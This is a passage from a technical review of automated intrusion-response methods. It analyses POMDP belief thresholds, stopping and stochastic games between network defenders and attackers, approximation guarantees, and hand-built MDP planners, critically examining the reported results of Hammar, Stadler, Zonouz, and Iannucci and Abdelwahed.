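The true threshold is higher, because another reading may show that the alarm was false. For the detector in the table above, solving the Bellman equation gives a threshold of about 85 percent. The defender then acts after three alerts in a row. It also acts after two alerts, a quiet step and another alert, which a rule requiring three consecutive alerts would not do. Over those four steps, the belief rises to 11 and then 61 percent, falls to 40 percent, and rises to 89 percent.

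The threshold is this high partly because the model treats the last stop as final. An operator who closes a gateway by mistake can reopen it, which limits the harm and justifies acting on less evidence. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), an earlier version with one stop, contains a small example in which a step under attack loses 90 and a correct stop earns 100. Delay carries a much larger penalty there, and the best policy stops at any belief of 35.7 percent or more.

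### The threshold theorem

Hammar and Stadler prove three results about the best policy:

- With one stop, there is a threshold α* such that stopping is best exactly when the belief is at least α*.
- If stopping is best at some belief with l − 1 stops left, it is also best at that belief with l stops left.
- With several stops, there is a threshold for each number of stops left, and α₁* ≥ α₂* ≥ … ≥ α_L*.

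The defender should therefore take the first action on the weakest evidence and save the last one, closing the gateway, for the strongest.

All three results assume the model just described, with fixed probabilities and an intrusion that never ends by itself. The thesis adds the condition that a step under attack must be a net loss, so R_int ÷ L + R_sla must be below zero. The third result also requires the observation probabilities to be "totally positive of order 2", or TP2. If f(o | s) is the probability of reading o in state s, and o′ ranks above o, then TP2 means that

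f(o′ | 1) · f(o | 0) ≥ f(o | 1) · f(o′ | 0)

In other words, the likelihood ratio never falls as the readings go up the ranking.

In the proof for one stop, the expected reward for stopping is a straight line in the belief b, here 50b. The value of the best policy is a convex function of the belief, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If stopping is best at two different beliefs, the best value lies on the line 50b at both. Between them, it can't rise above that line because it is convex, and it can't fall below the line because the defender is free to stop. Stopping is therefore best everywhere in between, so the beliefs at which stopping is best form a single interval. At a belief of 100 percent, waiting loses 9 and can at best earn the same 50 later, so stopping is best there and the interval extends up to certainty.

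When several stops are allowed, stopping leads to another decision problem with one stop fewer, so the value of stopping is no longer a straight line as a function of the belief. Hammar and Stadler instead apply the Bellman equation repeatedly and show that if the advantage of stopping grows with the belief in one iteration, it also grows with the belief in the next. Their argument uses TP2 to ensure that a higher current belief, or a higher reading, leads to a higher belief at the next time step.

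The net-loss condition is easy to violate by accident. With the paper's values and ten stops, the reward for service exactly cancels the intrusion loss of 1 per step. A defender who is certain of an attack then has no reason to hurry, and with more than ten stops, the defender does best by never finishing.

TP2 requires more than that attacks shift the alert counts upward overall. Hammar and Stadler write that it holds if the readings are stochastically monotone, but that term usually means only such an upward shift. Suppose the probabilities of zero, one and two alerts are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in normal operation and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under attack. Attacks shift the counts upward, but one alert doubles the odds of an attack while two raise them by only a quarter, so TP2 fails. With just two hidden states, however, the designer can always make TP2 hold by ranking the readings by likelihood ratio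 instead of by count. The belief threshold then still applies, although more alerts don't always mean more danger.

The worm model from the first section has more hidden states, so a belief consists of six probabilities, and no single number summarizes it. A 60 percent chance that a worm is still scanning may call for killing a process, whereas a 60 percent chance that it has installed itself may call for a reset. A single ranking of the readings may also not suit every stage, because scanning and installation typically produce different alerts. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge the related limit that their defender learns when to act but not which action to take. Their attacker also follows a fixed script.

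### Why larger models have no exact solution

A two-state belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a fine grid. Hammar's thesis shows that, in general, the number of beliefs a defender can reach in t steps is at most the product of the number of actions and the number of readings, raised to the power t. Kreidl and Frazier's web server has three responses and eight readings, so the limit after ten steps is about 63 trillion beliefs.

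Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observed. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

They also showed that even unlimited computing before deployment probably can't produce a stored form of the best policy that lets the running system look up its next action quickly and with modest memory. This matters for autonomic defense because its designers count on doing the heavy computation in advance.

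A designer might settle for a policy simple enough to write down compactly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is easier in theory but still intractable, and that even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard. Settling for a nearly best policy does not help either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

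These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to solve. Kreidl notes that approximate methods that exploit a problem's structure often run in acceptable time. The threshold theorem provides such structure by reducing the search from all possible policies to L thresholds. In Hammar and Stadler's simulations, a method that searched only for thresholds came close to the best possible reward within an hour, while a leading general-purpose POMDP solver had not converged by the end of the measured time.

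### What approximations give up

In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025), Hammar, Li and colleagues combined three approximations and proved guarantees for each. Their example is a service with several replicas, each safe or compromised, and the defender can restart replicas from a clean image. With eight replicas, the service has 256 possible states.

The first approximation is to estimate the belief with a particle filter, because an exact update takes time proportional to the square of the number of states. The filter keeps a sample of possible states, called particles, and uses the share of particles in each state as the belief. This estimate approaches the exact belief as the number of particles grows, but a small sample easily misses rare events. If the true probability of an attack is 1 percent, a random sample of 50 particles contains no attack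 about 60 percent of the time.

Aggregation then shrinks the planning problem. Hammar and colleagues group the replicas into zones and record only whether each zone contains a compromised replica, so eight replicas in two zones have four combined states instead of 256. They also round every belief to the nearest point on a grid. If the grid allows only probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the zones cut the number of beliefs from 32,896 to ten, few enough for a computer to solve the reduced problem exactly.

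The price is precision. With one replica and this coarse grid, a policy can change its action only at beliefs of 25 and 75 percent, so it can't represent a threshold of 85 percent. Hammar and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost is at most

ε ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest difference in the true optimal cost between two beliefs that round to the same grid point. The bound tells designers to group beliefs that are about equally costly. It seldom tells them how large the error is, because calculating ε requires the optimal cost that nobody can compute. If the designer leaves the states ungrouped and makes the grid ever finer, the error shrinks to zero, but the computation becomes impractical again. In the authors' example that happened beyond five replicas.

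The loss was modest where they could check it. With two zones, the error was below 5 percent relative to the optimal cost for one replica, and below 6 percent relative to the ungrouped solution for four. Larger systems have no exact solution to compare with. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Hammar and Bertsekas, 2025) partly fills this gap with conditions under which the estimate never exceeds the true optimal cost. A policy whose simulated cost is close to that lower bound must be close to optimal.

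The last step, rollout, happens while the system is running. For each possible response, the system simulates what would follow if it took that response now and used the precomputed policy afterwards. It then picks the response with the lowest expected cost. When the network changes, the operator updates the model used in the simulations, so the system adapts in seconds without retraining.

Rollout never does worse than the precomputed policy, provided that the system knows that policy's cost exactly. The running system only estimates this cost, from a limited number of simulations that it cuts off after some steps, so the guarantee holds approximately at best. The remaining distance from the best policy is at most the error in the estimated cost multiplied by 2γ^ℓ ÷ (1 − γ), where ℓ is the number of steps of lookahead. With γ = 0.99 and one step, the multiplier is 198, and looking ten steps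 ahead lowers it only to 181. In experiments, rollout did much better than this bound guarantees, sometimes cutting costs dramatically. Both guarantees also require the model to be correct, including its start probability and its fixed attacker.

A different shortcut keeps a separate belief for each part of the network. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) applies this to each component's recovery progress. Ten machines with six yes-or-no facts each then need 60 probabilities instead of one for each of more than a billion billion combinations. However, this method loses the links between machines. Suppose two servers share an administrator password, and the defender thinks it equally likely that an intruder has both or neither. Separate beliefs of 50 percent each would wrongly imply a one-in-two chance that exactly one of them is compromised.

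### When alerts are not independent

The belief update multiplies the odds by 12 for every alert, which is right only if each alert provides independent evidence, and real alerts often don't.

The simplest violation occurs when several sensors react to one event. If three sensors all report the same suspicious line in a log file, the defender has only one piece of evidence. Treating it as three multiplies the odds by 1,728 instead of 12. With a starting probability of 0.01, the belief then rises to 95 percent instead of 11 percent.

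False alarms can also persist. Suppose the detector still raises false alarms in 5 percent of safe steps, but each one has a 50 percent chance of repeating in the next step, as it might during a long backup job. Alerts under attack remain independent. After one, two and three alerts in a row, the probability of an attack is then 11, 14 and 17 percent, whereas the standard update gives 11, 61 and 95 percent. Runs of three or more false alarms occur about once every 160 steps instead of once every 8,400. With 30-second steps, a defender who uses the standard update and acts at 85 percent would respond to such a run about every 80 minutes instead of every 70 hours. A test that measured only the overall false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem, because that rate is 5 percent in both cases.

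Designers can correct for this by merging repeated alerts or by recording in the hidden state whether a false alarm is under way, which doubles the number of states. Kreidl points out that a model with several detectors also needs a probability for each combination of their outputs, and these probabilities may change with the defender's response. For Kreidl and Frazier's eighteen states, three responses and three detectors, a full observation model has 378 free probabilities, compared with 162 if the detectors are independent.

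Hammar and colleagues assume in their numerical example that alerts on different replicas are independent given the state. But replicas behind the same gateway serve the same visitors, so a harmless burst of traffic could raise alerts on all of them together. The model cannot represent this common cause, so the defender might restart every replica at once.

Quiet readings can mislead in the same way. In the two-state example, a belief of 61 percent falls below 1 percent after ten quiet steps, because the update treats each one as new evidence of safety. If the IDS has no rule for the intruder's technique, all ten readings are quiet for that same reason, and the belief should hardly have changed.

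## Mathematical analysis when the attacker adapts: games and wrong models

An intruder can also limit alerts on purpose by working only some of the time. Consider the server from the last section, with the same detector, an attack probability of 0.01 per step and a defender who acts at a belief of 85 percent. Suppose the intruder works in one step out of four, and the detector behaves during the other three as it does on a safe server. Even if every working step raises an alert, the belief peaks at about 75 percent, because the quiet steps undo nearly all that the alert added. If he works in one step out of ten, it peaks below 18 percent. Only a badly timed false alarm can then push the belief to 85 percent.

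The attacker can also provoke responses that cost the defender more than the attack does. In Kreidl's three-state example, defending, at a cost of 0.3 per use, was the best policy when attacks began with probability 0.1 per stage. If the attacker instead starts again as soon as the system recovers, the cost of that policy rises from 0.058 to 0.241 per stage, while waiting would cost 0.157.

Both tricks work because the defender took the attack probabilities as given and computed the best policy for them. Kreidl describes the attackers in such models as "naive and static" and expects capable intruders to go quiet when they think monitoring is most intense.

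### What a game adds

A stochastic game is an MDP with two or more decision-makers who have their own aims. The next state now depends on the defender's action d and the attacker's action a, through P(s′ | s, d, a). Let J(π_D, π_A) be the defender's expected discounted cost when the two sides follow policies π_D and π_A. In a zero-sum game the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so he tries to maximize J. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by switching alone:

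J(π_D*, π_A) ≤ J(π_D*, π_A*) ≤ J(π_D, π_A*), for every π_D and π_A

Kreidl notes that such a pair exists when the states and actions are finite. The pair may require random choices, as an invented example shows. Each night, a defender can check either a database or a web server. A break-in causes a loss of 3 on the database or 1 on the web server, unless the defender checked that machine. In past records, attackers chose the database nine times out of ten.

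| Defender's rule | Average loss if attackers behave as recorded | Average loss if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the database | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Check the database on a random three nights out of four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first rule is best for the records, but an attacker who works it out will switch to the web server. The second, the equilibrium policy, makes both targets equally attractive, so the attacker gains nothing by learning it. However, it costs more than seven times as much as the first rule against attackers who never adapt.

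In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower observes it and responds. In the example, the defender loses nothing by announcing the three-in-four odds. But if the attacker can see which machine the defender is checking that night, the defender loses an average of 1.5 by checking at random and would do better to always check the database.

Neither version so far includes a hidden attack. In a one-sided partially observed game, the defender sees only alerts, while the attacker sees the true state, the alerts and the defender's past actions. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for assuming the attacker sees this much: insiders can, defenders seldom know what an attacker can see, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve.

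The defender's belief update then has to include the attacker's policy:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, d, a) π_A(a | s, b) b(s) ÷ Z

Testbed experiments cannot measure the start probability, but it is now part of π_A, so solving the game gives its value. If the attacker's best policy is to start an attack with probability 0.2 while the defender's belief is low, the first alert raises that belief to 75 percent, compared with only 11 percent in the last section.

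### The Response and Recovery Engine

Zonouz's doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery* (2011), presents the Response and Recovery Engine (RRE), a response system built around a Stackelberg game. RRE models the protected system as an attack-response tree. The root represents the loss of a security property, such as the availability of a web service. AND and OR gates connect the root to the events that could cause this loss, and each leaf is an event that particular IDS alerts indicate. Responses are attached to nodes, and a successful response clears its node and everything beneath it.

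An expert writes up to three trees for each asset, one each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The trees list consequences, such as a crashed database, so the expert doesn't have to foresee every way an attacker might cause them.

RRE uses Bayes' rule to turn alerts into a probability for each leaf, then combines these probabilities up the tree. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. An OR gate gives 1 minus the product of their complements, so two events with probabilities of 80 and 30 percent yield 86 percent. Both rules assume the events are independent.

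The tree also defines the game. A state records which leaves are compromised, so n leaves give 2ⁿ states. An attacker's move compromises one more leaf, and a response clears some. The reward for a response is

(drop in the root's probability)^τ₁ × (cost of the response)^τ₂

where τ₁ lies between 0 and 1 and τ₂ is zero or negative, so RRE prefers responses that remove much risk cheaply. The result is a partially observable competitive Markov decision process, which is a POMDP with an opponent. RRE moves first, the attacker sees the move and answers, and RRE chooses the response that maximizes

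E[ r₁ + √γ · min over attacks of E( r₂ + √γ · V(b″) ) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two moves, and V(b″) is the value of the belief b″ that follows them. Each move discounts the future by √γ, so a full round of two moves discounts it by γ. The formula takes the minimum over the attacker's moves because RRE has no information about the attacker's goals and is designed to assume the move that is worst for the defender.

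Zonouz illustrates the choice with the control network of a small power grid. Alerts suggest that the attacker has compromised one of three generator controllers and the console from which operators run the grid. RRE can restart the controller, switch to a spare console or do nothing. It switches the console first because any one generator can carry the load, but the whole control system would fail if the attacker also took the server that computes the generators' settings.

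This reasoning happens at two levels. A local engine on each machine handles that machine's trees and sends the root probabilities to a central server, where they become the leaves of a tree for the whole network. The central engine can take actions that no single machine could choose well, and it provides some protection if an attacker captures a local engine. An expert has to design a new network tree for each network. The journal version, *RRE* (Zonouz, Khurana and colleagues, 2014), uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, to weigh several security goals at the network level.

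When it runs, RRE picks the single most likely state and plans as if that state were certain, rather than solving the full game. If the leaves are independent, it treats every event with a probability above 50 percent as certain and ignores every event below that. The previous section showed that the right threshold depends on the consequences of responding and of not responding. A 45 percent chance of losing the grid's controls may well justify a response, but RRE would ignore it.

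RRE also looks only a few moves ahead when trees are large. With the complete set of states, it found a response for trees of up to 45 nodes within about two minutes. Looking four steps ahead, it handled 120 nodes in 30 seconds, and looking two steps ahead, it handled more than 900 nodes in under 40 seconds. Those times come from a 2000s desktop processor, but the worm in Kreidl and Frazier's example needed only tens of seconds to install itself.

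Zonouz compared RRE with a lookup table on a tree with six leaves, starting from each of its 64 states and using an attacker who always made the most harmful move. When the two sides took turns, RRE's recovery cost was never higher than the table's. When the attacker moved twice for every response, RRE did worse than the table in five of the 64 cases because it had planned for an attacker who moves only once. The first result is weak evidence, since the test attacker behaved just as RRE assumes, and the thesis does not report how much RRE lowered the recovery cost. Zonouz also criticizes earlier POMDP-based defenses for ignoring the attacker's next move, but did not include one in the comparison.

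### A stopping game against an attacker who chooses his moment

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) instead keeps the uncertainty and simplifies almost everything else. Its game extends the stopping problem of the last section. The state is "no intrusion", "intrusion" or "ended". The attacker decides when to start and may later withdraw, which ends the game. The defender has seven actions in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway. Both sides choose simultaneously in each 30-second step.

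With l actions left, the defender gains 20/l for acting during an intrusion and loses 2/l for acting without one. It also loses 1 for each step of an intrusion in which it takes no defensive action. The probability that an intrusion ends in a given step rises from 7 percent with seven actions left to 50 percent with one left. The attacker can always stay away or withdraw, so the defender's expected total at equilibrium is never positive.

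If the alert counts satisfy the TP2 condition from the last section, the defender's best response to any attacker policy is again a set of belief thresholds. The attacker's best response also uses thresholds if the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises and always acts when certain. He starts an intrusion only while the probability of a defensive action is low enough, and withdraws once it is high enough. The equilibrium strategies are randomized. The defender's probability of acting rises gradually around each threshold, so the attacker has no fixed line to stay just below.

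The defender's prospects are worst when it puts the probability of an intrusion at about 25 percent. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 percent, but that at that level the defender would already be using up its actions.

They used fictitious self-play to find the equilibrium. Each side computes a best response to the other's current policy, adopts a random mixture of all the best responses it has found so far, then repeats. The threshold result reduces each search for a best response to seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker. The program shifts all of a player's thresholds slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves toward the better one.

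Exploitability measures progress. It is the total that the two sides could still gain by switching to a best response, so it is zero at an equilibrium. In the simulations it settled at a small value after about 100 rounds, and a training run of 500 rounds took about five hours. A general method that did not use thresholds converged much more slowly.

The learned policy improved while the attacker was learning, and two fixed rules got worse. One rule acted on any alert, and the other acted after the Snort IDS had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned policy and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the any-alert rule, because it had usually used all its actions before the attacker arrived.

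Measuring the benefit of the game formulation would require a comparison with a policy trained against a fixed attacker, and neither rule is such a policy. Hammar and Stadler write that a direct comparison with earlier policies was not feasible, because most belonged to custom simulators and the rest addressed different problems. But they could have trained a threshold policy against a fixed attacker in their own simulator and then let the attacker learn to beat it. Without that test, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the game formulation or from tracking a belief, which the fixed rules don't do.

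Their attacker also adapts only his timing. Once inside, he runs commands drawn at random from a list, so he never switches to quieter techniques or sets off alerts as a decoy.

### Rationality, aims and commitment

The games replace fixed attack probabilities with assumptions about the attacker's mind. The assumption that the attacker is rational is the least troublesome. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium policy limits the defender's loss against every attacker, and one who makes mistakes does less harm. The defender's belief may be wrong in that case, because the defender calculated it for a different opponent, but the limit still holds. However, the defender gives up the chance to exploit the mistakes, which raises its loss from 0.10 to 0.75 in the two-machine example.

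The attacker's aims matter more. If he wants only the web server, a defender who knows this can check it every night and lose nothing, while the equilibrium policy still loses 0.75. Acting on a wrong guess about his aims can be worse than not guessing. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organizations responded as they would to extortion. Its real purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

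RRE plans for the worst case, so it does not have to assume one attacker motive. But the worst case is defined by the defender's own scale of losses. If the tree has no entry for stolen designs, RRE will not protect them, however much the attacker wants them.

A defender can also try to infer the aim from the attacker's actions. Kreidl describes a game, developed with two colleagues, in which the defender watches a series of attacks and must decide whether they come from a spammer, who targets the mail servers, or a spy, who targets the file servers. The spy wants to hit the file servers as often as possible before the defender recognizes him. In their experiments, an equilibrium was likely to exist if the defender kept watching until the evidence was strong enough, but unlikely if the defender always decided after a fixed number of attacks.

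Software is well suited to commitment because it carries out a policy as stated. The difficulty is that RRE's calculation assumes the attacker makes one move after each response. Zonouz concludes that the attacker then cannot do more damage than RRE predicts. A program that breaks into three machines while RRE is still computing violates this assumption, and the five losses against the lookup table show the harm this can cause. An operator override or a software update that changes the policy also breaks the commitment.

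### When a fixed attacker is the better model

Much hostile traffic comes from programs that do not adapt. A worm runs the same steps on thousands of servers and doesn't slow down when one defender kills its process. Kreidl cites the web-server defense as a successful use of a fixed-attacker model against such worms. The worm's author may change the next version, but the designer can re-estimate the probabilities in the meantime.

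Even when some attackers adapt, an equilibrium policy may lead to higher expected losses than a fixed one. In the two-machine example, random checks lead to lower expected losses than always checking the database only if more than 72 percent of attacks come from adaptive attackers. That threshold would change with different losses, but a defender can try to estimate the proportion of attacks that come from adaptive attackers from its own incidents.

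Games are also harder to solve. RRE used a detailed model of the system but ignored uncertainty about its state at run time, while Hammar and Stadler kept that uncertainty in a model with only two states and a terminal state. A designer who models a single decision-maker can include more detail about the network for the same computing effort. Against a worm, knowing which machine it has reached is probably more useful than knowing how it would respond to a policy it cannot observe.

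### Learning when the model may be wrong

An equilibrium holds only for a particular model, with fixed detection rates and a fixed network. Hammar and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed model in a method called Conjectural Online Learning. In their game, the state is the number of compromised servers. The attacker can try to compromise another server, and the defender can recover all of them, which interrupts service. Some of the game's parameters, such as the alert rates, are unknown and may change.

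Each side starts with a set of candidate models, called conjectures, and a probability for each. The true model need not be in the set. At every step the defender does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates that predicted the latest alerts well.
2. It draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, along with a guess about how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
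3. It updates its belief about the servers and works out what such an attacker would do next.
4. It chooses a response by rollout, the short simulated lookahead from the last section, as if the chosen candidate were true.

If the real parameters stop changing, and every alert pattern that occurs is possible under some candidate, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that fit best. The measure of misfit is

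K(θ̄) = E[ ln( P(i | θ, b) ÷ P(i | θ̄, b) ) ]

where θ is the true model, θ̄ a candidate and i what the player observes. The average runs over the beliefs b that come up in play.

The model that best fits the data can still be a bad one. Suppose the detector fires in 10 percent of safe steps, but the defender considers only 5 and 20 percent possible. The misfit is 0.021 for 5 percent and 0.037 for 20 percent, so after 10,000 readings of a safe server, about three and a half days, the defender will almost certainly be convinced that the rate is 5 percent. It will then treat each alert as multiplying the odds of an attack by 12 when the true figure is 6, and more data will not correct this error.

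Once the defender is confident in one candidate, it is also slower to adapt. If the false-alarm rate now rises to 20 percent, a rate the defender did consider, it needs roughly 1,150 more readings, or nine and a half hours, before it again judges the two candidates equally likely. During that time it will mistake many false alarms for attacks. The convergence theorem for model parameters doesn't cover this period because it requires the parameters to stay constant.

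Hammar and colleagues call the point where the process settles a Berk-Nash equilibrium. There, each side does the best it can given its conjectures and limited lookahead, and the conjectures fit the data that this behavior produces. They prove that if play settles, it settles at such an equilibrium, but not that play must settle. If a defender at equilibrium recovers servers at the first sign of trouble, it collects no data on long intrusions, so it may never correct a wrong conjecture about them.

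The guarantees for rollout are similarly limited. Here rollout is sure to match or beat the starting policy only in the conjectured model, and the error bound holds only if the conjectures predict the game correctly for as many steps as the defender looks ahead. On the real network, a bad conjecture can therefore make the updated policy worse than the one it replaced.

Wrong models can hurt the attacker as well. Hammar and colleagues give the example of an intruder whose correct map of a network becomes outdated when the defender changes the configuration. The intruder then has to learn too, and each probe he sends to do so may raise an alert.

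## Computed experiments with hand-built models: planning ahead on realistic systems

The models in the last three sections are small enough for a reader to check much of the arithmetic. A controller for a real server must track more details, such as whether the firewall is on, which programs are out of date and whether a recent backup exists. In the work described here, experts write these details into an MDP or POMDP by hand, along with the effects and costs of each response, and a program called a planner computes which responses to make. The main claim is that planning a sequence of responses works better than picking the best single response each time.

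### A controller assembled from parts

*A Probabilistic Approach to Autonomic Security Management* (Iannucci and Abdelwahed, 2016) describes an MDP controller for a node in a computing cluster. Its state consists of seven probabilities, each that a particular known attack is under way, and eleven attributes of the machine, including whether its firewall is on, which addresses it blocks and how detailed its logs are. One of the attacks is a port scan, in which the attacker probes the machine for services to attack, and the other six are exploits that each take over a particular service.

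The controller uses the seven probabilities from the IDS directly and does not update a belief of its own. It compares them with two preset thresholds. It does nothing below the lower threshold, takes precautions between the two, and may use general countermeasures above the higher one. Attack-specific responses require a probability of 1.

Every action has preconditions, which limit when the controller can use it, and effects, which give the probabilities of the next states. For example, before the controller can block an attacker's address, it must turn on the firewall, alert the administrator and raise the logging level to at least two. The block is then certain to end a port scan. The expert describes each attack and each action once, by its effect on the machine, instead of matching every attack with every response. Seven attacks and 17 actions therefore require 24 descriptions rather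 than 119 pairings, though Iannucci and Abdelwahed expect the work to require a more skilled administrator.

The reward for an action a is always a penalty:

R(a) = −w_t · T(a)/T_max − w_c · C(a)/C_max − w_i · I(a)

T is the time the action takes, C is its cost, and I is its impact on normal service, from 0 to 1. T_max and C_max are the largest values in the list of actions, and the administrator sets the three weights. These are some of the values Iannucci and Abdelwahed used:

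| Action | Time (seconds) | Cost | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block source address | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Quarantine host | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reboot | 60 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Software update | 600 | 300 | 0.1 |
| Backup | 3,600 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Manual repair | 3,600 | 200 | 0 |

With equal weights, this scale counts an hour of response time as much as a complete loss of service. It also leaves out how long the impact lasts, so isolating a machine for a minute scores the same as isolating it for a day. T_max is the time taken by the slowest action in the list, so adding a slower action makes every other delay count for less, even if the controller never uses it.

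The reward also penalizes only responses, not failure, so an attacker's activity affects the reward only through the time the responses take. Because the planner has to continue until the machine is clean, it cannot reproduce Kreidl's result that waiting under attack is sometimes best.

The plans also depend on the definition of "clean". In these experiments, a clean system has no blocked addresses, so the fastest plan against a port scan blocks the attacker's address and immediately unblocks it. This makes sense in the model because a blocked attacker never tries again. Iannucci and Abdelwahed chose this goal to illustrate a full cycle of defense and recovery, and write that a real system would be unlikely to require it.

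### Where the 56 percent comes from

Iannucci and Abdelwahed report that planning ahead cut the time to resolve a threat by up to 56 percent. They set up a virtual cluster with a deliberately vulnerable machine and attacked it with real exploits. The Snort IDS recognized only one of the six exploits at first, so they studied the attack traffic and wrote rules for the other five. One rule raises an alert whenever the characters ":)" appear in a message to the file-transfer service. They concede that this rule would cause many false alarms in production.

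Iannucci and Abdelwahed got the 56 percent figure by simulating each policy 10,000 times in the MDP and adding up the hand-set times of its actions, not by timing responses on those machines. Their baseline was the same planner with the discount factor γ set to 0 instead of 0.9, so it considered only the immediate penalty of each action.

After an exploit, both versions usually spent a few seconds on alerts, logging and the firewall, and then rebooted the machine, which ends the attack with probability 0.3. If the reboot failed, the far-sighted version made a backup and updated the vulnerable software. The one-step version quarantined the machine because that took only five seconds. The model does not allow software updates on a quarantined machine, so this version then made a backup and spent an hour on manual repair. The listed times for the far-sighted plan total 4,278 seconds, 41 percent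 less than the 7,283 seconds for the one-step plan. The reported maximum reduction of 56 percent is an average that also covers less common plans.

These two plans take different amounts of time almost entirely because manual repair takes an hour and the update takes ten minutes.

Resolution time is also a questionable measure of success. The one-step plan isolates the compromised machine after 78 seconds, whereas the far-sighted plan leaves it connected for more than an hour while the backup and update run, long enough for an intruder to copy a great deal of data. A reward that penalized every minute of the intruder's access could well reverse the ranking.

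The far-sighted version was almost certain to score higher, because the experiment used the same model to compute the policies and to evaluate them. A planner that finds the best sequence of actions in a model will do at least as well in that model as one that looks a single step ahead, apart from small effects of discounting. The experiment therefore measures how much planning ahead helps if the model is right. It can't reveal errors in the model, because the same errors affect the scores.

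The controller in the MDP always sees whether a reboot has worked. If the IDS on a real network missed one in five intruders who survive a reboot, the controller would stop too early in 14 percent of incidents, with the intruder still inside, and record a quick success. Other errors, such as overestimating how often a reboot works, would do little harm. A reboot takes one minute and may save 70 minutes, so it is worth trying even if it works only one time in 50.

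In *Model-Based Response Planning Strategies for Autonomic Intrusion Protection*, Iannucci and Abdelwahed (2018) repeated the comparison with a slightly larger model. The one-step planner took 115 percent longer than the far-sighted one to resolve an exploit, and 116 percent longer when a port scan accompanied it. The two planners did equally well at minimizing cost. Each test put all the weight on time, cost or impact rather than a combination of them.

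The 2018 tests also included an approximate planner that simulates a sample of possible futures. It was only 6 percent slower than the exact planner at resolving attacks. But when the aim was to minimize disruption during the combined attack, it did worse than the one-step planner, which does not look ahead. Its plans had 39 percent more impact than the exact planner's, compared with 22 percent more for the one-step planner.

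Finally, Iannucci and Abdelwahed added an attacker as a second player, who must complete a port scan before launching an exploit. In one game the scan took 60 seconds, and the controller blocked it in time and then updated the software. In a second game the scan took five seconds, and the exploit succeeded before the controller could stop it. Blocking the attacker's address no longer helped, because the compromised machine had opened the connection to the attacker.

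### Keeping the state space small

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible states, so 50 attributes give about a million billion states. Iannucci, Chen and Abdelwahed, in *High-Performance Intrusion Response Planning on Many-Core Architectures*, measured planning times on an artificial problem. The exact planner needed 71 seconds with 50 attributes and 50 actions. The approximate planner, which simulated ten futures, took less than two seconds with 1,000 of each. Special processors doubled the exact planner's speed, but exponential growth in the number of states soon offsets a fixed speedup.

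These figures are weaker evidence about real networks than they seem. In the 2018 tests, the exact planner used at most 71 gigabytes of memory, far too little to store a million billion states, so the problem it solved must have been much smaller than the number of attributes suggests. The problem was also very easy. Every action had a one-in-ten chance of ending the episode, and half of the actions carried a penalty of 1 and the other half 2, so the best policy was to repeat any action with a penalty of 1. The exact planner averaged a total penalty of 10.07, and the approximate one averaged 10.86 with 30 simulated futures. Choosing at random would average 15. No action in this problem prepares for another, so the problem doesn't test whether sampling can find a plan like "turn on the firewall, raise the logging level, then block the address."

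Iannucci, Abdelwahed and colleagues, in *A Model-Integrated Approach to Designing Self-Protecting Systems*, tried to avoid the growth by leaving out irrelevant attributes. An administrator draws the system in a graphical tool, and a program converts the drawing into an MDP. It then reduces the MDP as follows:

1. It starts with the attributes that the security policy mentions, such as "the web server is not under attack".
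2. It adds every attribute that can affect them through an action's preconditions or effects.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more attributes, and discards the rest.

Iannucci and colleagues prove that this reduction does not change the value of the best policy. To shrink the state space further, the program can start with only the attributes that the attack has pushed outside their safe values. The researchers call the number of these attributes the scope of the attack. The state space then grows with the scope rather than with the size of the system, but the proof no longer applies.

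They tested this shortcut on a model with an application server, a web server and a database server, extending the attack one attribute at a time. The reduced MDP could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the full one, although it still grew exponentially with the scope. The plans were as good as those from the full model up to a scope of four, while the attack stayed on the application server, but were worse at a scope of five, when the attack reached the web server.

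The cause was that the program had discarded the quarantine action as irrelevant, since that action does not refer to the web server's software vulnerability. The security policy accepted a vulnerable web server as safe if it was in quarantine, which takes five seconds. Without that option, the reduced planner had to fix the vulnerability with a 30-minute update. A shortcut that keeps only the actions directly related to the damage can easily lose general measures such as quarantine, which work against many kinds of attack.

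The experiment varied the extent of the attack but always used the same three servers, so it supports the claim about scope better than the claim that system size does not matter.

### When the system changes

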